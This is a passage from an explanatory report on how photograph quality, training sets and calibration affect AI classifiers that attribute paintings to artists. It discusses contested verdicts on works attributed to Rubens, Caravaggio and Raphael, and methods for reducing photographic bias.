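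The two tasks also require networks to learn opposite things. Ypsilantis and colleagues trained their best network on pairs of images. It learned to group two photographs of one object, or a photograph and an altered copy of it, and to separate very similar photographs of different objects. It would typically learn to separate two Rembrandt etchings of the same subject, while an attribution classifier needs to group them. Four in five of the altered copies had changed colours, and one in five was grey, so the network learned to rely little on colour. That helps with snapshots, but colour may be part of the evidence for who painted a work.

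One of their comparisons supports the distinction. They matched visitor photographs using networks that other researchers had trained for different purposes, with no further training. A network trained on everyday photographs got 46.4% right, while the same type of network, trained to name the painter among 350 candidates, got 18.0%. The gap may not come entirely from the training task, because the two networks also learned from different collections of images. No one appears to have tried the reverse test, in which a network trained to recognise individual works attributes unfamiliar ones.

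Stress tests that use famous paintings are harder to interpret when the network may have seen those paintings in training. Ypsilantis and colleagues started their best network from one trained on about a billion Instagram images, which they expect to include many artworks. A network that has already seen *The Night Watch* may attribute a very poor photograph of it to Rembrandt because it recognises the picture. That result would be little evidence of how well the network would attribute a disputed portrait that has never been on the internet.

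### Painter attribution from degraded files

No published study appears to have measured how a painter-attribution network's accuracy changes as blur, noise, JPEG compression or loss of resolution increases. Nor does any appear to have compared such a network's attributions for a studio photograph and a visitor's photograph of the same painting, or for a whole painting and a cropped view of it. The closest experiment is de Rooij's, which altered only the colours of WikiArt images.

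Anyone with a phone can now ask a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, who painted a picture. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested six of these models on 39,530 WikiArt images by 128 artists. They asked each model twice whether an image was a real painting by a named artist, once with the right name and once with a wrong one. GPT-4.1-mini mostly answered "no" both times, and Pixtral mostly answered "yes". The two best models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, were right more than 70% of the time on each question, where guessing gives 50%. All six are small models from 2024 and 2025, so larger current ones may do better.

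Fu and colleagues gave the models WikiArt's images unaltered and did not vary the photograph. Their two-question design would suit a test on degraded images because it exposes models that favour one answer. If blur made a model answer "no" more often, its accuracy would rise on wrong names and fall on right ones, and an average of the two could hide the change.

Other benchmarks for these models also concentrate on knowledge of art. *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues, 2024) tests four models on the style, author and period of paintings. *Pothen* (2026) requires five catalogue details about a museum object and gives credit only if they fit the same object. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still give a different answer for a new photograph of the same object.

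Damaged files also reduce accuracy in a related task, identifying which AI image generator produced a picture. Networks can learn to distinguish the faint traces that generators leave in the pixels, much as they might learn brushwork. In *Are handcrafted filters helpful for attributing AI-generated images?* (2024), the best method identified the source of 99.1% of undamaged images. This fell to 90.5% after JPEG compression at quality 95, which most people would not notice, and to 43.8% after shrinking the images to a quarter of their width.

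Programs that only have to separate AI-generated pictures from real ones show a similar weakness. *A Single Simple Patch is All You Need for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compared four such detectors and found that all performed worse under blur and compression, with generally very low accuracy below JPEG quality 90. *SFLD* (2025) helps to explain why. A detector that relied on low-level detail performed worse even at quality 100, the mildest setting, while one that relied on broader features of the image still performed well after JPEG compression.

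Painters' marks are larger than these traces, so the percentages do not carry over to paintings. Shrinking a file from 100 pixels per centimetre of painting to 25 is the same fourfold reduction that more than halved the accuracy of generator attribution, yet Frank and Frank chose to work at about 25 pixels per centimetre. *SFLD* uses damage to find out what a network relies on, since a network that fails when fine detail disappears must have depended on it. By the same logic, an attribution classifier that kept its accuracy under heavy blur would probably be relying on composition, colour or subject rather than brushwork, whatever its developers claimed.

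A more recent result shows that networks can learn to tolerate the kinds of damage included in their training. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained one network to distinguish images from 25 generators, using compressed, blurred and resized copies as well as clean images. The network scored 98.0% on clean images, and heavy blur was the hardest of the four kinds of damage tested. Three of those four were also used in training, so the test shows less about how the network handles unfamiliar damage.

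### Prints, posters and photographs of photographs

An owner may have a printed reproduction, perhaps varnished and framed, without knowing it, and a dishonest seller may photograph a good print and call it the original. No published study appears to have tested an attribution classifier on a print, poster or screen image in place of the original painting. Forgery studies mostly concern new pictures painted by hand. *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), for example, trains a network to recognise the work of the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi.

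A classifier is likely to accept a print as the artist's work, because every positive image in its training set is itself a photograph or scan of a painting. A photograph of a poster made from a museum's photograph is also a reproduction. It differs from the training image only in the ways that two photographs of one painting can differ, and developers try to make their programs ignore those differences.

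The second photograph does add some damage. When one blur follows another, their strengths combine as

σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

with both measured in pixels of the final image. Two blurs of half a pixel give 0.71, and a pattern that repeats every four pixels then keeps 54% of its contrast, against 73% after one. A single photograph with a slightly softer lens would give the same figure, so blur alone cannot show that an image came from a print.

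The printing process leaves better evidence, but it is visible only at high resolution. The colours in commercial posters are made up of rows of tiny ink dots, often about 59 rows to the centimetre. To record them, an image needs at least two pixels per row, or about 118 pixels per centimetre. At Frank and Frank's 25 pixels per centimetre, and even at the 50 that Afifi and colleagues used, the dots blend into smooth colour. Careless shrinking can also turn the dots into false stripes (aliasing), which a network might treat as texture. A photograph of a screen can contain similar false patterns from the display's grid of pixels.

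A network trained on close-up photographs of originals and prints could probably learn to separate them by the printing dots. It would be a separate program from an attribution classifier, trained on different images, and it might fail on printing methods missing from those images. A flat print also lacks raised paint, though this hardly shows under standard museum lighting. Under a lamp at a low angle, the ridges of paint on an original cast shadows that change when the lamp moves, while the highlights reproduced in a flat print stay the same.

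Fu and colleagues asked six models whether an image was "a real painting" by a named artist. That question covers both who designed the picture and whether the object in front of the camera is the original, and a yes-or-no answer cannot separate the two. None of the models accepted the *Mona Lisa* as real. They may have failed to recognise Leonardo's painting, or some may have treated the file as a copy, which in a sense it is.

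## What part do photographs play in disputed attributions?

Most public disputes about attribution software concern verdicts by Art Recognition, a Swiss company that judges paintings from photographs. News reports give the verdict as a percentage and seldom mention the photograph. To find out whether the photograph affected the result, an outsider would need to know which image file the company analysed, how many pixels it had per centimetre of paint, and how a second photograph of the same painting scored. The company's web pages on three well-known cases, Caravaggio's *Lute Player*, the de Brécy Tondo and a portrait linked to Anthony van Dyck, include none of this. They do describe training sets and methods, which can sometimes explain a disagreement even if the photograph had no effect.

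### Two verdicts on *Samson and Delilah*

The National Gallery in London bought *Samson and Delilah* as a Rubens in 1980. In 2021 the company Art Recognition put the probability that Rubens had not painted it at 91.78%. According to The Next Web (2021), the company trained a neural network on images of Rubens's works, split into patches, and compared the picture with 148 genuine Rubens paintings. Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Peter Paul Rubens Really Paint ‘Samson and Delilah’?* reports that the company repeated the experiments with the same result, and that the network classified every patch as fake with a probability above 90%.

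If the company used the same image each time, the repeats show that random variation in training did not decide the verdict. They do not test the photograph, because any fault in the file was there every time. The uniform result across patches isn't specific evidence of another painter either, because an unfamiliar lens or colour profile could also lower every patch's score.

Soon after the verdict on *Samson and Delilah*, Elgammal and Finnefrock (2021) argued in *Is AI really ready to solve the problems that have had art historians stumped?* that a program could reject a painting because of traces that the camera or scanner left in the image, such as compression or lens distortion. Museums use different equipment, so these traces vary. They compare this to medical networks that learned to diagnose pneumonia and Covid-19 partly from stray text on hospital X-rays. They do not claim that this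 happened to *Samson and Delilah*, but they were reluctant to accept the verdict without a peer-reviewed account of the method.

The company also tested another Rubens in the National Gallery, *A View of Het Steen in the Early Morning*, and gave it a 98.76% probability of being genuine. If both images came from the gallery's own photographers, this is some evidence against a photographic explanation, since the network accepted a Rubens that the gallery had photographed. The evidence would be much weaker if *Het Steen* had been among the training images, which is possible because Art Recognition says it aims to include all of an artist's validated works.

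Afifi and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on *Samson and Delilah* in 2025, though only narrowly. Several differences between the two tests could explain this. Art Recognition used 148 works by Rubens for comparison, while Afifi and colleagues used 85, and each team chose its own works by other artists. The two networks probably also relied on different features. Afifi and colleagues' network works only on tiles about ten centimetres wide, but Art Recognition told Holland that it also uses zoomed-out views, which can teach a network about composition and colour.

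Büttner's CODART article gives another reason why the choice of training works matters. Rubens's paintings on panel have a streaky underlayer, while those on canvas have an opaque grey one, and the difference shows in photographs. *Samson and Delilah* is on panel, so a network trained mostly on canvases might give it a lower probability of being by Rubens.

The painting's condition is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Afifi and colleagues say that the 1982 restoration, which included cleaning, retouching and thinning the panel, altered the surface and may have reduced their program's confidence. But unless one team used a photograph taken before 1982, both were judging the same restored painting, and the restoration could explain the different verdicts only if it affected the two networks differently.

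The photographs may have differed a great deal in detail. Art UK lists *Samson and Delilah* as 185 by 205 centimetres. At Afifi and colleagues' 50 pixels per centimetre, an image of it would have about 95 million pixels, which fits their count of 380 tiles. They do not name the source of the file, but they report using software to check the images for noise, glare, reflections and perspective distortion. A photograph of the same panel at the minimum size that Art Recognition now asks of clients would have about 16 pixels per centimetre. A brushstroke five millimetres wide would span 25 pixels in the first image and about 8 in the second.

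The National Gallery's *Peter Paul Rubens, 'Samson and Delilah', about 1609-10* offers a low-resolution download and a licensed file for reproductions up to A3 size. If the gallery prepared the larger file for printing at the usual 300 dots per inch, it has about 19 pixels per centimetre of the painting. Holland does not say whether Art Recognition used one of these files or one from an agency, and neither do Elgammal and Finnefrock. Until each team scores the other's image, nobody can tell whether the photograph, the training set or the network caused their disagreement.

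The gallery still attributes the painting to Rubens. It told Holland that its curators and scientists had found compelling evidence for his authorship using the latest imaging and analytical techniques, and that no Rubens specialist had doubted the attribution. That evidence does not depend on which photograph a classifier used.

### The versions of *The Lute Player*

Caravaggio's *Lute Player* exists in three closely related versions. Scholars accept the one in the Hermitage in St Petersburg as his. The Metropolitan Museum of Art exhibited the version from the Wildenstein collection as a Caravaggio in 1990. Sotheby's sold the one from Badminton House in 2001 as a work from his circle, for £71,000. In September 2025 Art Recognition announced an 85.7% probability that Caravaggio painted the Badminton picture. Art Recognition's *Caravaggio’s Lute Player* gives the Wildenstein picture 38%.

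Keith Christiansen, the former Metropolitan Museum curator who had championed the Wildenstein picture, disputes both conclusions, according to Kallir. Sotheby's told Hyperallergic that it saw no reason to question its cataloguing (*AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*).

The company describes its analysis as a reproducible way to break a tie between experts. Running the same program on the same file should give the same number, but that does not show what score a new photograph would get. The Wildenstein verdict is more vulnerable, since a change of 12 percentage points would bring the picture to an even chance, while the Badminton picture would have to lose about 36 points.

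The two images may also have come from different kinds of sources. Busiakiewicz (2025), in *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment*, says that Clovis Whitfield, the art historian who owns the Badminton picture, chose to have it tested, so he could have supplied a fresh photograph. The Wildenstein picture is in a private collection, and the company may have had to use an existing reproduction. If so, differences in sharpness or colour could explain part of the gap between 85.7% and 38%.

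The training set could also explain the scores. The Badminton and Hermitage pictures both show flowers on a marble slab, while the Wildenstein version shows musical instruments on a decorated table covering. The Hermitage picture is an undisputed Caravaggio, so it was probably one of the positive examples. Holland reports that the network learned compositional structures as well as shapes and colours, so it could have scored the Badminton picture highly because it was trained on nearly the same composition labelled "Caravaggio". This would raise the score of a good copy as much as that of an original. Art Recognition could check this by retraining the network without the Hermitage picture and scoring the other two again.

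Besides citing the score, Whitfield argues that the Badminton picture matches a biography of 1642, which describes a window reflected in a carafe and dewdrops on the flowers. Anyone can compare those details with the painting, and a slightly soft photograph would not change them.

### *The Bath of Diana*, patch by patch

Rubens's *The Bath of Diana* is lost, but several versions survive. In March 2025 Art Recognition presented an analysis of one version, long considered a copy, in a private French collection. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens's most famous works?*, gives the results for the 29 patches analysed.

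| Probability of Rubens | Number of patches | Company's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 10 | Clearly authentic |
| 60–80% | 8 | Authentic |
| 50–60% | 7 | Inconclusive |
| Below 50% | 4 | Not authentic |

The figure of Diana was among the rejected parts. Popovici concluded that Rubens painted some of the picture and suggested that his workshop might have painted the rest.

Comparing patches within one photograph avoids some of the usual problems. All 29 patches share a camera, a colour profile and a file, so these are less likely to explain a difference between Diana and her surroundings. Elgammal and Finnefrock make a similar point about separating a master from his assistants, because both worked on the same painting. Glare, uneven light, blurred corners and a restorer's retouching can still affect one part of a picture more than another.

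The number of accepted patches depends much more on the photograph. If a different photograph lowered every score by ten points, all seven inconclusive patches would fall below 50%, and the number rejected would rise from 4 to 11. If it raised every score by ten points, those seven would be classified as authentic, and the number accepted would rise from 18 to 25.

A mixture of high and low scores does not prove that several people worked on a painting. Afifi and colleagues tested *Aurora abducting Cephalus*, which they accept as a sketch by Rubens, and their program assigned him only 13 of its 20 tiles (65%). That is close to the 62% of patches that Art Recognition assigned to him in *The Bath of Diana*. But a studio copy of his portrait of the Duke of Buckingham got low scores from Afifi and colleagues' program everywhere except in two fragments of the face, which scored near the threshold.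 This gives some support to Art Recognition's view that a pure copy would score low throughout. The two companies use different networks and thresholds, so neither comparison can settle the matter.

Büttner, who chairs the Centrum Rubenianum in Antwerp, rejected the attribution. He told Harris that a condition report made it clear the picture was "not the real thing", although he also said Art Recognition's software was good. Because his objection rests on the painting's physical state, a second photograph would not answer it. Harris's article does not say which photograph the company used or whether it excluded restored areas.

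### The de Brécy Tondo

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child, 95 centimetres across, that resembles Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford used facial recognition to compare the faces in the two paintings. Paint and Painting reports similarities of 97% for the Madonna and 86% for the child. The researchers treat faces with a similarity of 75% or more as identical. Art Recognition's analysis gave an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint the Tondo.

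The programs answered different questions, so their disagreement can be explained without the photographs. According to Art Recognition's *Raphael*, facial recognition is built to match a face despite changes in angle, lighting and image quality. The Bradford result may therefore depend little on the photograph, but an accurate copy of Raphael's Madonna by another painter would also pass the test. Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests* reports that many art historians rejected the claim.

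Ugail then developed a model designed for attribution, which also found that the Tondo was most likely by Raphael, according to Artnet News. The difference in training is the more obvious explanation here. Art Recognition says the Bradford team used 49 images, with no imitations of Madonna paintings among the negative examples, while its own training set had more than 100 images, including fake Madonnas. If all the Madonnas in a training set are by Raphael, a network could learn to treat the subject as evidence of his authorship.

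This account comes from one side of the dispute and does not rule out an effect of the photograph. The company does not say on its page whether the two teams analysed the same image of the Tondo. The page links to the company's full Raphael training set, so other researchers could train a network on those images and score several photographs of the Tondo.

Experts also disagree when they have the object in front of them. In 2022 the National Gallery of Art in Washington decided that its *Girl with a Flute* was by an imitator of Vermeer, while the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, after its own analysis, exhibited it as a Vermeer. The Times (2025) reports that Art Recognition's software attributed the painting to Vermeer with "high certainty". Fewer than 40 Vermeers survive, and Popovici told the newspaper that the company can add training examples by mathematically combining known paintings. These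 examples can show more variations of Vermeer's style, but they keep the colours and sharpness of the original photographs, so they do little to prepare a network for an unfamiliar camera. The newspaper does not say which photograph the company analysed.

### Büttner's criticism and the van Dyck portrait

In a 2023 article, Büttner responded to the *Samson and Delilah* verdict. Besides complaining about files labelled 300 dpi, he questioned the number of reference works. A company had said that about 200 images were normally enough, but Rubens produced some 1,800 painted compositions and 800 oil sketches, so 200 works would be less than a tenth of his output. Büttner wanted companies to disclose their data, their algorithm and their reasons for choosing particular paintings. In his view, results produced in the existing way could not justify either attributing a painting to an artist or rejecting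 an attribution.

Art Recognition responded by inviting Büttner to work on a case. In 2024, he, Alita De Feudis and Popovici published a study of a portrait of the Marqués de Leganés. Scholars had long questioned its attribution to van Dyck. The Tokyo Fuji Art Museum owns the accepted original, and another version is in Madrid. According to Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck's Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán*, Büttner checked the selection of confirmed van Dycks for the training set and examined the disputed painting himself. He concluded that van Dyck had not painted it, and the network put the probability of that at 79%.

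The joint work answered his criticism that outsiders could not judge how the company chose its reference paintings. The company does not mention image resolution or colour in its account, so there is no sign that the study dealt with his objections to the photographs. Agreement on one painting is also weak evidence for the software, because earlier scholars had already doubted the portrait and a program that rejected everything would have given the same answer.

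Other agreements have similar limits. Art Recognition gave a van Gogh self-portrait in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and conventional research also supports the attribution. The portrait's colours are unusually subdued for van Gogh, so an unusual palette in the paint did not prevent a high score, but this does not test colour changes introduced by photography. Popovici also told Holland that the company's models identified all the Beltracchi forgeries she had analysed as fake, with very high probabilities. That is a useful test because the right answers are known. To rule out an effect of the image source, the company would also need to show that the same models classify genuine paintings as genuine when they are photographed in the same way as the forgeries.

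### What services ask of a photograph

In its current instructions, Art Recognition asks clients to avoid shadows, reflections, blur, frames and unnecessary background, and to send several photographs where possible. The instructions do not specify whether the company scores each photograph separately, combines them or chooses the best one. Separate scores would show the client how much the verdict depends on the photograph. The instructions set a minimum number of pixels but no minimum per centimetre of paint, and they do not call for a colour chart. At the minimum size, a photograph of the de Brécy Tondo would have about 32 pixels per centimetre, twice as many as a photograph of *Samson and Delilah*.

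The instructions do not specify a file format either. They say that clients can send files larger than 15 megabytes through a transfer service. An uncompressed colour image at the minimum size is 36 megabytes, so a client who wants to avoid the extra step will probably send a compressed one.

The company also asks about restoration, retouching and overpainting, and asks for conservation reports or an annotated image if the client has them. It may mask heavily restored areas so that the program analyses only the rest of the painting, because restoration can make scores misleading even when the photograph is good.

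Art Recognition's training images come from different sources than the photographs its clients submit. An earlier version of the company's FAQs mentions an in-house database and agreements with the picture agencies Scala and Bridgeman Images, and Büttner names a third agency, akg-images. A client's phone picture may therefore differ from the images of accepted works in lighting, lens and processing, even if the client follows every instruction. Training on copies with altered lighting should reduce the effect of these differences, but the company has not published figures on how much.

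In November 2025 the Center for Art Law, a New York non-profit, issued its framework, written with Art Recognition. It recommends that developers disclose how changes in image resolution, lighting and camera affect their models, but it does not specify any of these for the photographs clients submit. Popovici and colleagues also recommend checking a system independently before anyone relies on it. They warn that a program trained only on high-resolution images may be unreliable on photographs of damaged works. They want any verdict used in a legal dispute to include the sources of the training data and known error rates.

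The recommendations in the Center for Art Law's *Guidelines for AI and Art Authentication* (2025) are proposed best practices, so developers can ignore them. They came out two months after the Badminton verdict. A later report that followed them would show the owner how much the model's score typically changes with a different camera. It might not include a second photograph of the owner's painting, because the guidelines do not include that step.

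The public cases are a small and selective sample. Harris reports that Art Recognition had completed more than 500 evaluations by March 2025. The company publicised its verdicts on two museum pictures, *Samson and Delilah* and *Girl with a Flute*, but it keeps clients' results strictly confidential and issues certificates only for positive ones, so many other verdicts may never become known. An owner who got different verdicts from two photographs of the same painting would have little reason to publish both.

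## Which methods reduce the effect of capture conditions?

Developers can standardise photographs before the classifier receives them, train it on more varied images, or change how it turns scores into an attribution. They can also replace the photograph with a scan of the paint's relief. Researchers have tested few of these methods on two photographs of the same painting, and several of the methods also remove information about the painter.

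### Colour charts and imaging standards

A colour chart is a card of printed squares whose colours a laboratory has measured. The photographer places it beside the painting under the same light, and software looks for the correction that brings the photographed squares closest to their measured values. A common choice is a three-by-three matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖M cᵢ − tᵢ‖²

where cᵢ holds the red, green and blue values recorded for square i, and tᵢ holds the correct ones. A widely used chart has 24 squares. These give 72 equations for the nine numbers in M, so one dirty square does limited harm.

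In the earlier example of an invented colour classifier, a warm cast lowered the score for one patch from 60% to 41%. Under the same cast, a grey square with a true value of 0.50 in each channel would be recorded as (0.55, 0.50, 0.425). Dividing the photograph's red, green and blue channels by 1.10, 1.00 and 0.85 restores the patch's colour and its score. If the correction left red 2% too strong and blue 2% too weak, the score would be 57%, which could still matter for a painting near the threshold.

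Museum standards set limits on such errors. In the United States, the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative grades digitised images from one star to four, with stricter limits on colour, tone, sharpness and evenness of lighting at the higher grades. These limits are meant for archives and human viewers, and a classifier may need stricter limits on some properties and looser ones on others. Bigras and colleagues allow light to vary by two-tenths of a stop across a painting, so one area can receive up to 15% more light than another. With typical gamma encoding, this makes the differences between strokes about 6.5% larger in the brighter area. Half a pixel of blur, which most viewers would miss, changes a four-pixel texture about four times as much as this uneven lighting does.

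Measuring sharpness requires a separate test target, a printed black edge set at a slight angle to the pixel grid. Software uses the edge to measure how much contrast survives at each spatial frequency. If one photograph has a blur of σ = 0.8 pixels and another has 0.5, blurring the second by a further √(0.8² − 0.5²) = 0.62 pixels makes them equally soft. Matching a whole collection this way makes every image as soft as the worst one. At σ = 0.8, a pattern that repeats every four pixels keeps only 45% of its contrast. The extra blur also smooths noise, so the two photographs would still differ in grain.

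Few photographs from old transparencies or auction listings include a colour chart, so developers can usually correct only the new photograph, not those already in the training set. If the old film turned van Gogh's blues purple, an accurate new photograph won't match the training images. With Jacobsen and Nielsen's Bruegel drawings, a contrast fault did far more harm when only the test images had it than when all the images did. Scanning every work the same way, as with Caspers's still lifes, avoids the mismatch. Rescaling images to a fixed number of pixels per centimetre removes the part due to scale.

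### Training on altered copies

Augmentation leaves the archive as it is and teaches the network to expect variation. Each time an image comes up in training, the program applies a random alteration T, such as a colour shift or a little blur, and keeps the label. Training then minimises the average loss over all the images and alterations:

(1/N) Σᵢ E_T[L(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

Here f is the network, L is the loss, and E_T is the average over the random alterations. A network that relied on a file's exact colour balance would do badly on the altered copies, so training pushes it towards evidence that the alterations don't change.

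Random alteration can leave a confounding factor in place. Suppose the artist's photographs have a blur of σ = 1.0 pixel and the imitators' have 0.1, as might happen with old transparencies and new digital files. If the program adds a random blur of 0 to 0.5 pixels to both, the artist's images end up between 1.0 and 1.12 and the imitators' between 0.1 and 0.51. The ranges don't overlap, so the network can still separate the two sets by sharpness. Because added blur can't make the artist's images sharper, the developer would have to soften the imitators' images to at least 1.0.

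Strong blur during training can erase the brushwork that distinguishes two painters. A blur of σ = 2 pixels leaves a pattern that repeats every four pixels with 0.7% of its contrast. Brushwork at that scale with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels shrinks to 0.03 levels, which disappears when the file rounds to whole numbers. If two painters' brushwork differs only in that texture, their blurred patches no longer contain the difference but still carry opposite labels. Without other cues, the network's best prediction is 50%, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, per patch. It can lower that loss only by using other differences between the two sets, such as colour or subject, and those cues then influence its attributions of sharp photographs too.

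A large enough network could in principle use brushwork evidence for sharp images and other evidence for blurred ones, but nobody appears to have measured whether this happens with paintings. In the closest results, which come from other tasks, training on damaged images slightly weakened the recognition of museum works but seems to have helped the network that identified image generators. It seems safer to match the blur added in training to the range measured in clients' photographs than to rely on a strong setting to cover everything.

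### Choosing patches by entropy

Some patches contain little except plain background, where grain or uneven light may be the strongest pattern. Frank and Frank leave such patches out. They measure the visual variety of a tile by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at grey level i. A tile of a single grey has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. A tile qualifies if its entropy is at least that of the whole image.

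Comparing each tile's entropy with that of its whole image gives some protection against contrast errors. Halving the contrast removes about one bit from both, so mostly the same tiles qualify. Noise is harder to deal with. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 levels gives a flat tile an entropy of about 3.5 bits but adds almost nothing to a tile that already spans many tones, so it can push empty background towards the cut-off. Entropy also depends only on how often each grey level occurs, so scrambling a tile's pixels would not change its entropy.

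Selecting tiles by entropy can affect the two classes differently. More tiles qualified from the Rembrandts than from the other paintings, so Frank and Frank added a few extra non-Rembrandts to balance the classes. If one class had noisier photographs, more of its tiles might qualify for a reason unrelated to the paint. Entropy selection is useful for skipping empty areas, but a blurred tile with a wide range of tones still qualifies easily.

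### Generated training images

An image generator can enlarge a small training set. Loures and colleagues cut 200 crops from each painter's real works, shrank them from 1,024 to 512 pixels wide, and used them to adapt the generator Stable Diffusion to that painter. They trained some classifiers on generated images alone and others on real and generated images together. The table compares the two approaches by ROC-AUC on the held-out real painting, for the five artists with published figures for both.

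| Painter | Real paintings in the set | Trained on real images | Trained on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainsborough Dupont | 7 | 0.8746 | 0.9756 |
| John Hoppner | 9 | 0.5976 | 0.6627 |
| Thomas Barker | 14 | 0.9593 | 0.9480 |
| George Morland | 22 | 0.9217 | 0.9387 |
| Thomas Gainsborough | 23 | 0.8540 | 0.8580 |

The painters with the fewest works gained most. Part of the gain came from denser sampling of each image, which the classifiers in the last column also used. With the original sampling, Dupont scored 0.9659 and Hoppner 0.6330, so the denser sampling accounts for nearly half of Hoppner's improvement but only about a tenth of Dupont's. Each artist's score comes from a single test painting.

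The method has a basic weakness as a remedy for capture conditions. The generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so its pictures are likely to repeat their colours and softness rather than add the variation that a second camera would. Shrinking the crops had also already removed the finest detail. The team adapted a separate generator to each painter, and each generator may leave its own traces in the pixels. A classifier could use those traces, which real paintings lack, instead of the painter's style. This may be one reason why the classifiers trained only on generated images did so much worse on some of the real paintings.

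Generated images could better reduce the effect of capture conditions if they varied the photograph and kept the painting fixed. Bartkowiak and colleagues varied the viewing angle this way by generating views of museum pictures in imaginary galleries, but their aim was to recognise known works, not to attribute paintings.

### Declining to judge an unfamiliar image

A classifier gives a score to any image, even one unlike anything in its training set. Smith and colleagues found that their Pollock program gave high scores to fractal patterns drawn by a computer. They say the program applies only to poured paintings, and they call a passing score a "necessary but not sufficient condition". Someone therefore has to check that an image belongs to the right category before relying on its score.

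A program can do part of this check. It measures the distance between the new image's features and those of the nearest training image, and declines to give a verdict if the distance is too large. If the developer set the limit so that 95% of held-out photographs fell within it, the program would also reject 5% of ordinary images. This check might have caught the photograph of peppers that Jacobsen and Nielsen's classifier treated as a plausible candidate. It would miss a fault that doesn't affect the features, and it could reject a genuine painting with an unusual subject. Taking a better photograph helps to show whether the photograph or the subject caused the rejection, because it would fix only a problem with the photograph.

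*Verification of historical sketches via one-class learning on compact feature representations* treats attribution as a test of whether a drawing is by a claimed artist or by anyone else. This suits a field in which nobody can list every possible author. The developer reports two error rates at a stated threshold: false rejection, the share of genuine works rejected, and false acceptance, the share of other works accepted.

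Capture conditions can change the rates of false rejection and false acceptance even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose genuine works score 0.80 on average and others 0.55, each with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.70. If the scores follow a bell curve, the program rejects about 11% of genuine works and accepts 3% of the others. A soft lens that lowered every score by 0.05 would raise false rejections to 27% and cut false acceptances to 0.6%. The program would seem stricter, although only the photographs had got worse. Reports of error rates should therefore describe the photographs used.

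### Calibrated scores and the Rembrandt study

As Navigating.art's essay explains, a score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated. One simple way to calibrate it is to divide the logit z by a constant, called the temperature, before converting it to a score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses T so that scores on held-out paintings match how often the program is right. With z = 2.2, the uncorrected score is 90%. If the program is overconfident and the best T is 2, the score falls to 75%. The correction does not change the ranking of paintings or move any of them across 50%.

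A temperature fitted to museum files may not be valid for phone pictures. Verdicts given 80% confidence might be right 80% of the time on museum files but less often on phone pictures, and the score would not show the difference. Checking this requires phone pictures of many paintings of known authorship. With 20 verdicts at 80%, the observed success rate would typically miss the true one by about nine percentage points, and with 200 by about three. Many painters left too few undisputed works for the larger test.

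In October 2026, Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues published the most prominent recent attempt at calibrated attribution, *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They report 95.8% accuracy on the cases in which their program was highly confident, and recall of up to 97.9%. They say they calibrated it thoroughly to avoid overconfidence. The program also marks the areas that most influenced a decision, so that an expert can examine them.

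Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 91.5%. The dataset contained 1,325 paintings, including 311 accepted Rembrandts, 158 works by his pupils and 223 by his teachers and contemporaries. The rest were by artists who had influenced him or whose style had looked similar to his in earlier computer studies. A program that always answered "not Rembrandt" would be right for about 77% of these paintings.

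If both accuracy figures come from the same test and the program was highly confident about 80% of the paintings, its accuracy on the rest would be roughly 74%. If it was highly confident about 60%, its accuracy on the rest would be roughly 85%. Disputed works are probably overrepresented among these less confident cases. Alto Adige's *L'IA aiuta ad attribuire i dipinti, precisione al 96% su Rembrandt* omits the high-confidence condition and reports an accuracy close to 96% for telling Rembrandt's works from those of others.

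Arias–Rosales and colleagues describe their dataset as balancing quality with quantity, but their abstract does not state what image quality they required. Alto Adige reports that the images came from public archives and the official websites of 102 museums and collections. That variety makes it harder for the network to succeed by learning one institution's photographic style. Source and label could still be linked, because the museums that own most of the Rembrandts may photograph differently from those that own most of his pupils' work. According to Múlt-kor, the network uses edges, colours, light and brushstrokes, all of which can be affected by a change of photograph. The published accuracy applies to the collected images and does not show how well the network would classify a new photograph of the same Rembrandt.

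### Scoring several photographs

Repeating the photograph is the cheapest remedy, and it measures the problem as well as reducing it. Suppose the score of a patch is the painting's true average plus an error shared by the whole photograph, with standard deviation σ_c, plus an error of the patch's own, with standard deviation σ_p. The mean over m photographs with n patches each then has a standard deviation of

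√(σ_c²/m + σ_p²/(mn))

With σ_c = 0.05, σ_p = 0.20 and 380 patches per photograph, the standard error from one photograph is 0.051. Cutting ten times as many patches from that photograph lowers it only to 0.050, while using four photographs lowers it to 0.026.

Adding patches helps a program that has very few. When Chen and Alves-Oliveira used a single random patch per painting for both training and testing, accuracy was 62.3%, far below their result with all the patches. But they made only one scan of each painting, so extra patches could not remove an error in the scan itself.

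The formula assumes that the photographs' errors are independent. Four pictures taken with one phone beside one window share most of their faults, so their average would look more reliable than it is. A useful set would vary the camera, light and position, and the report would give each score as well as the mean, because an owner learns more from a range of 45% to 70% than from an average of 58%. Nobody appears to have published such a set of scores for a disputed painting. The nearest experiment is Jacobsen and Nielsen's use of two cameras on Jorn's work.

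### Scanning the surface instead

A height map records how far each point of the paint is above or below its surroundings. It contains no colour, so white balance and yellowed varnish have little direct effect on it. The position of a studio lamp also has little direct effect.

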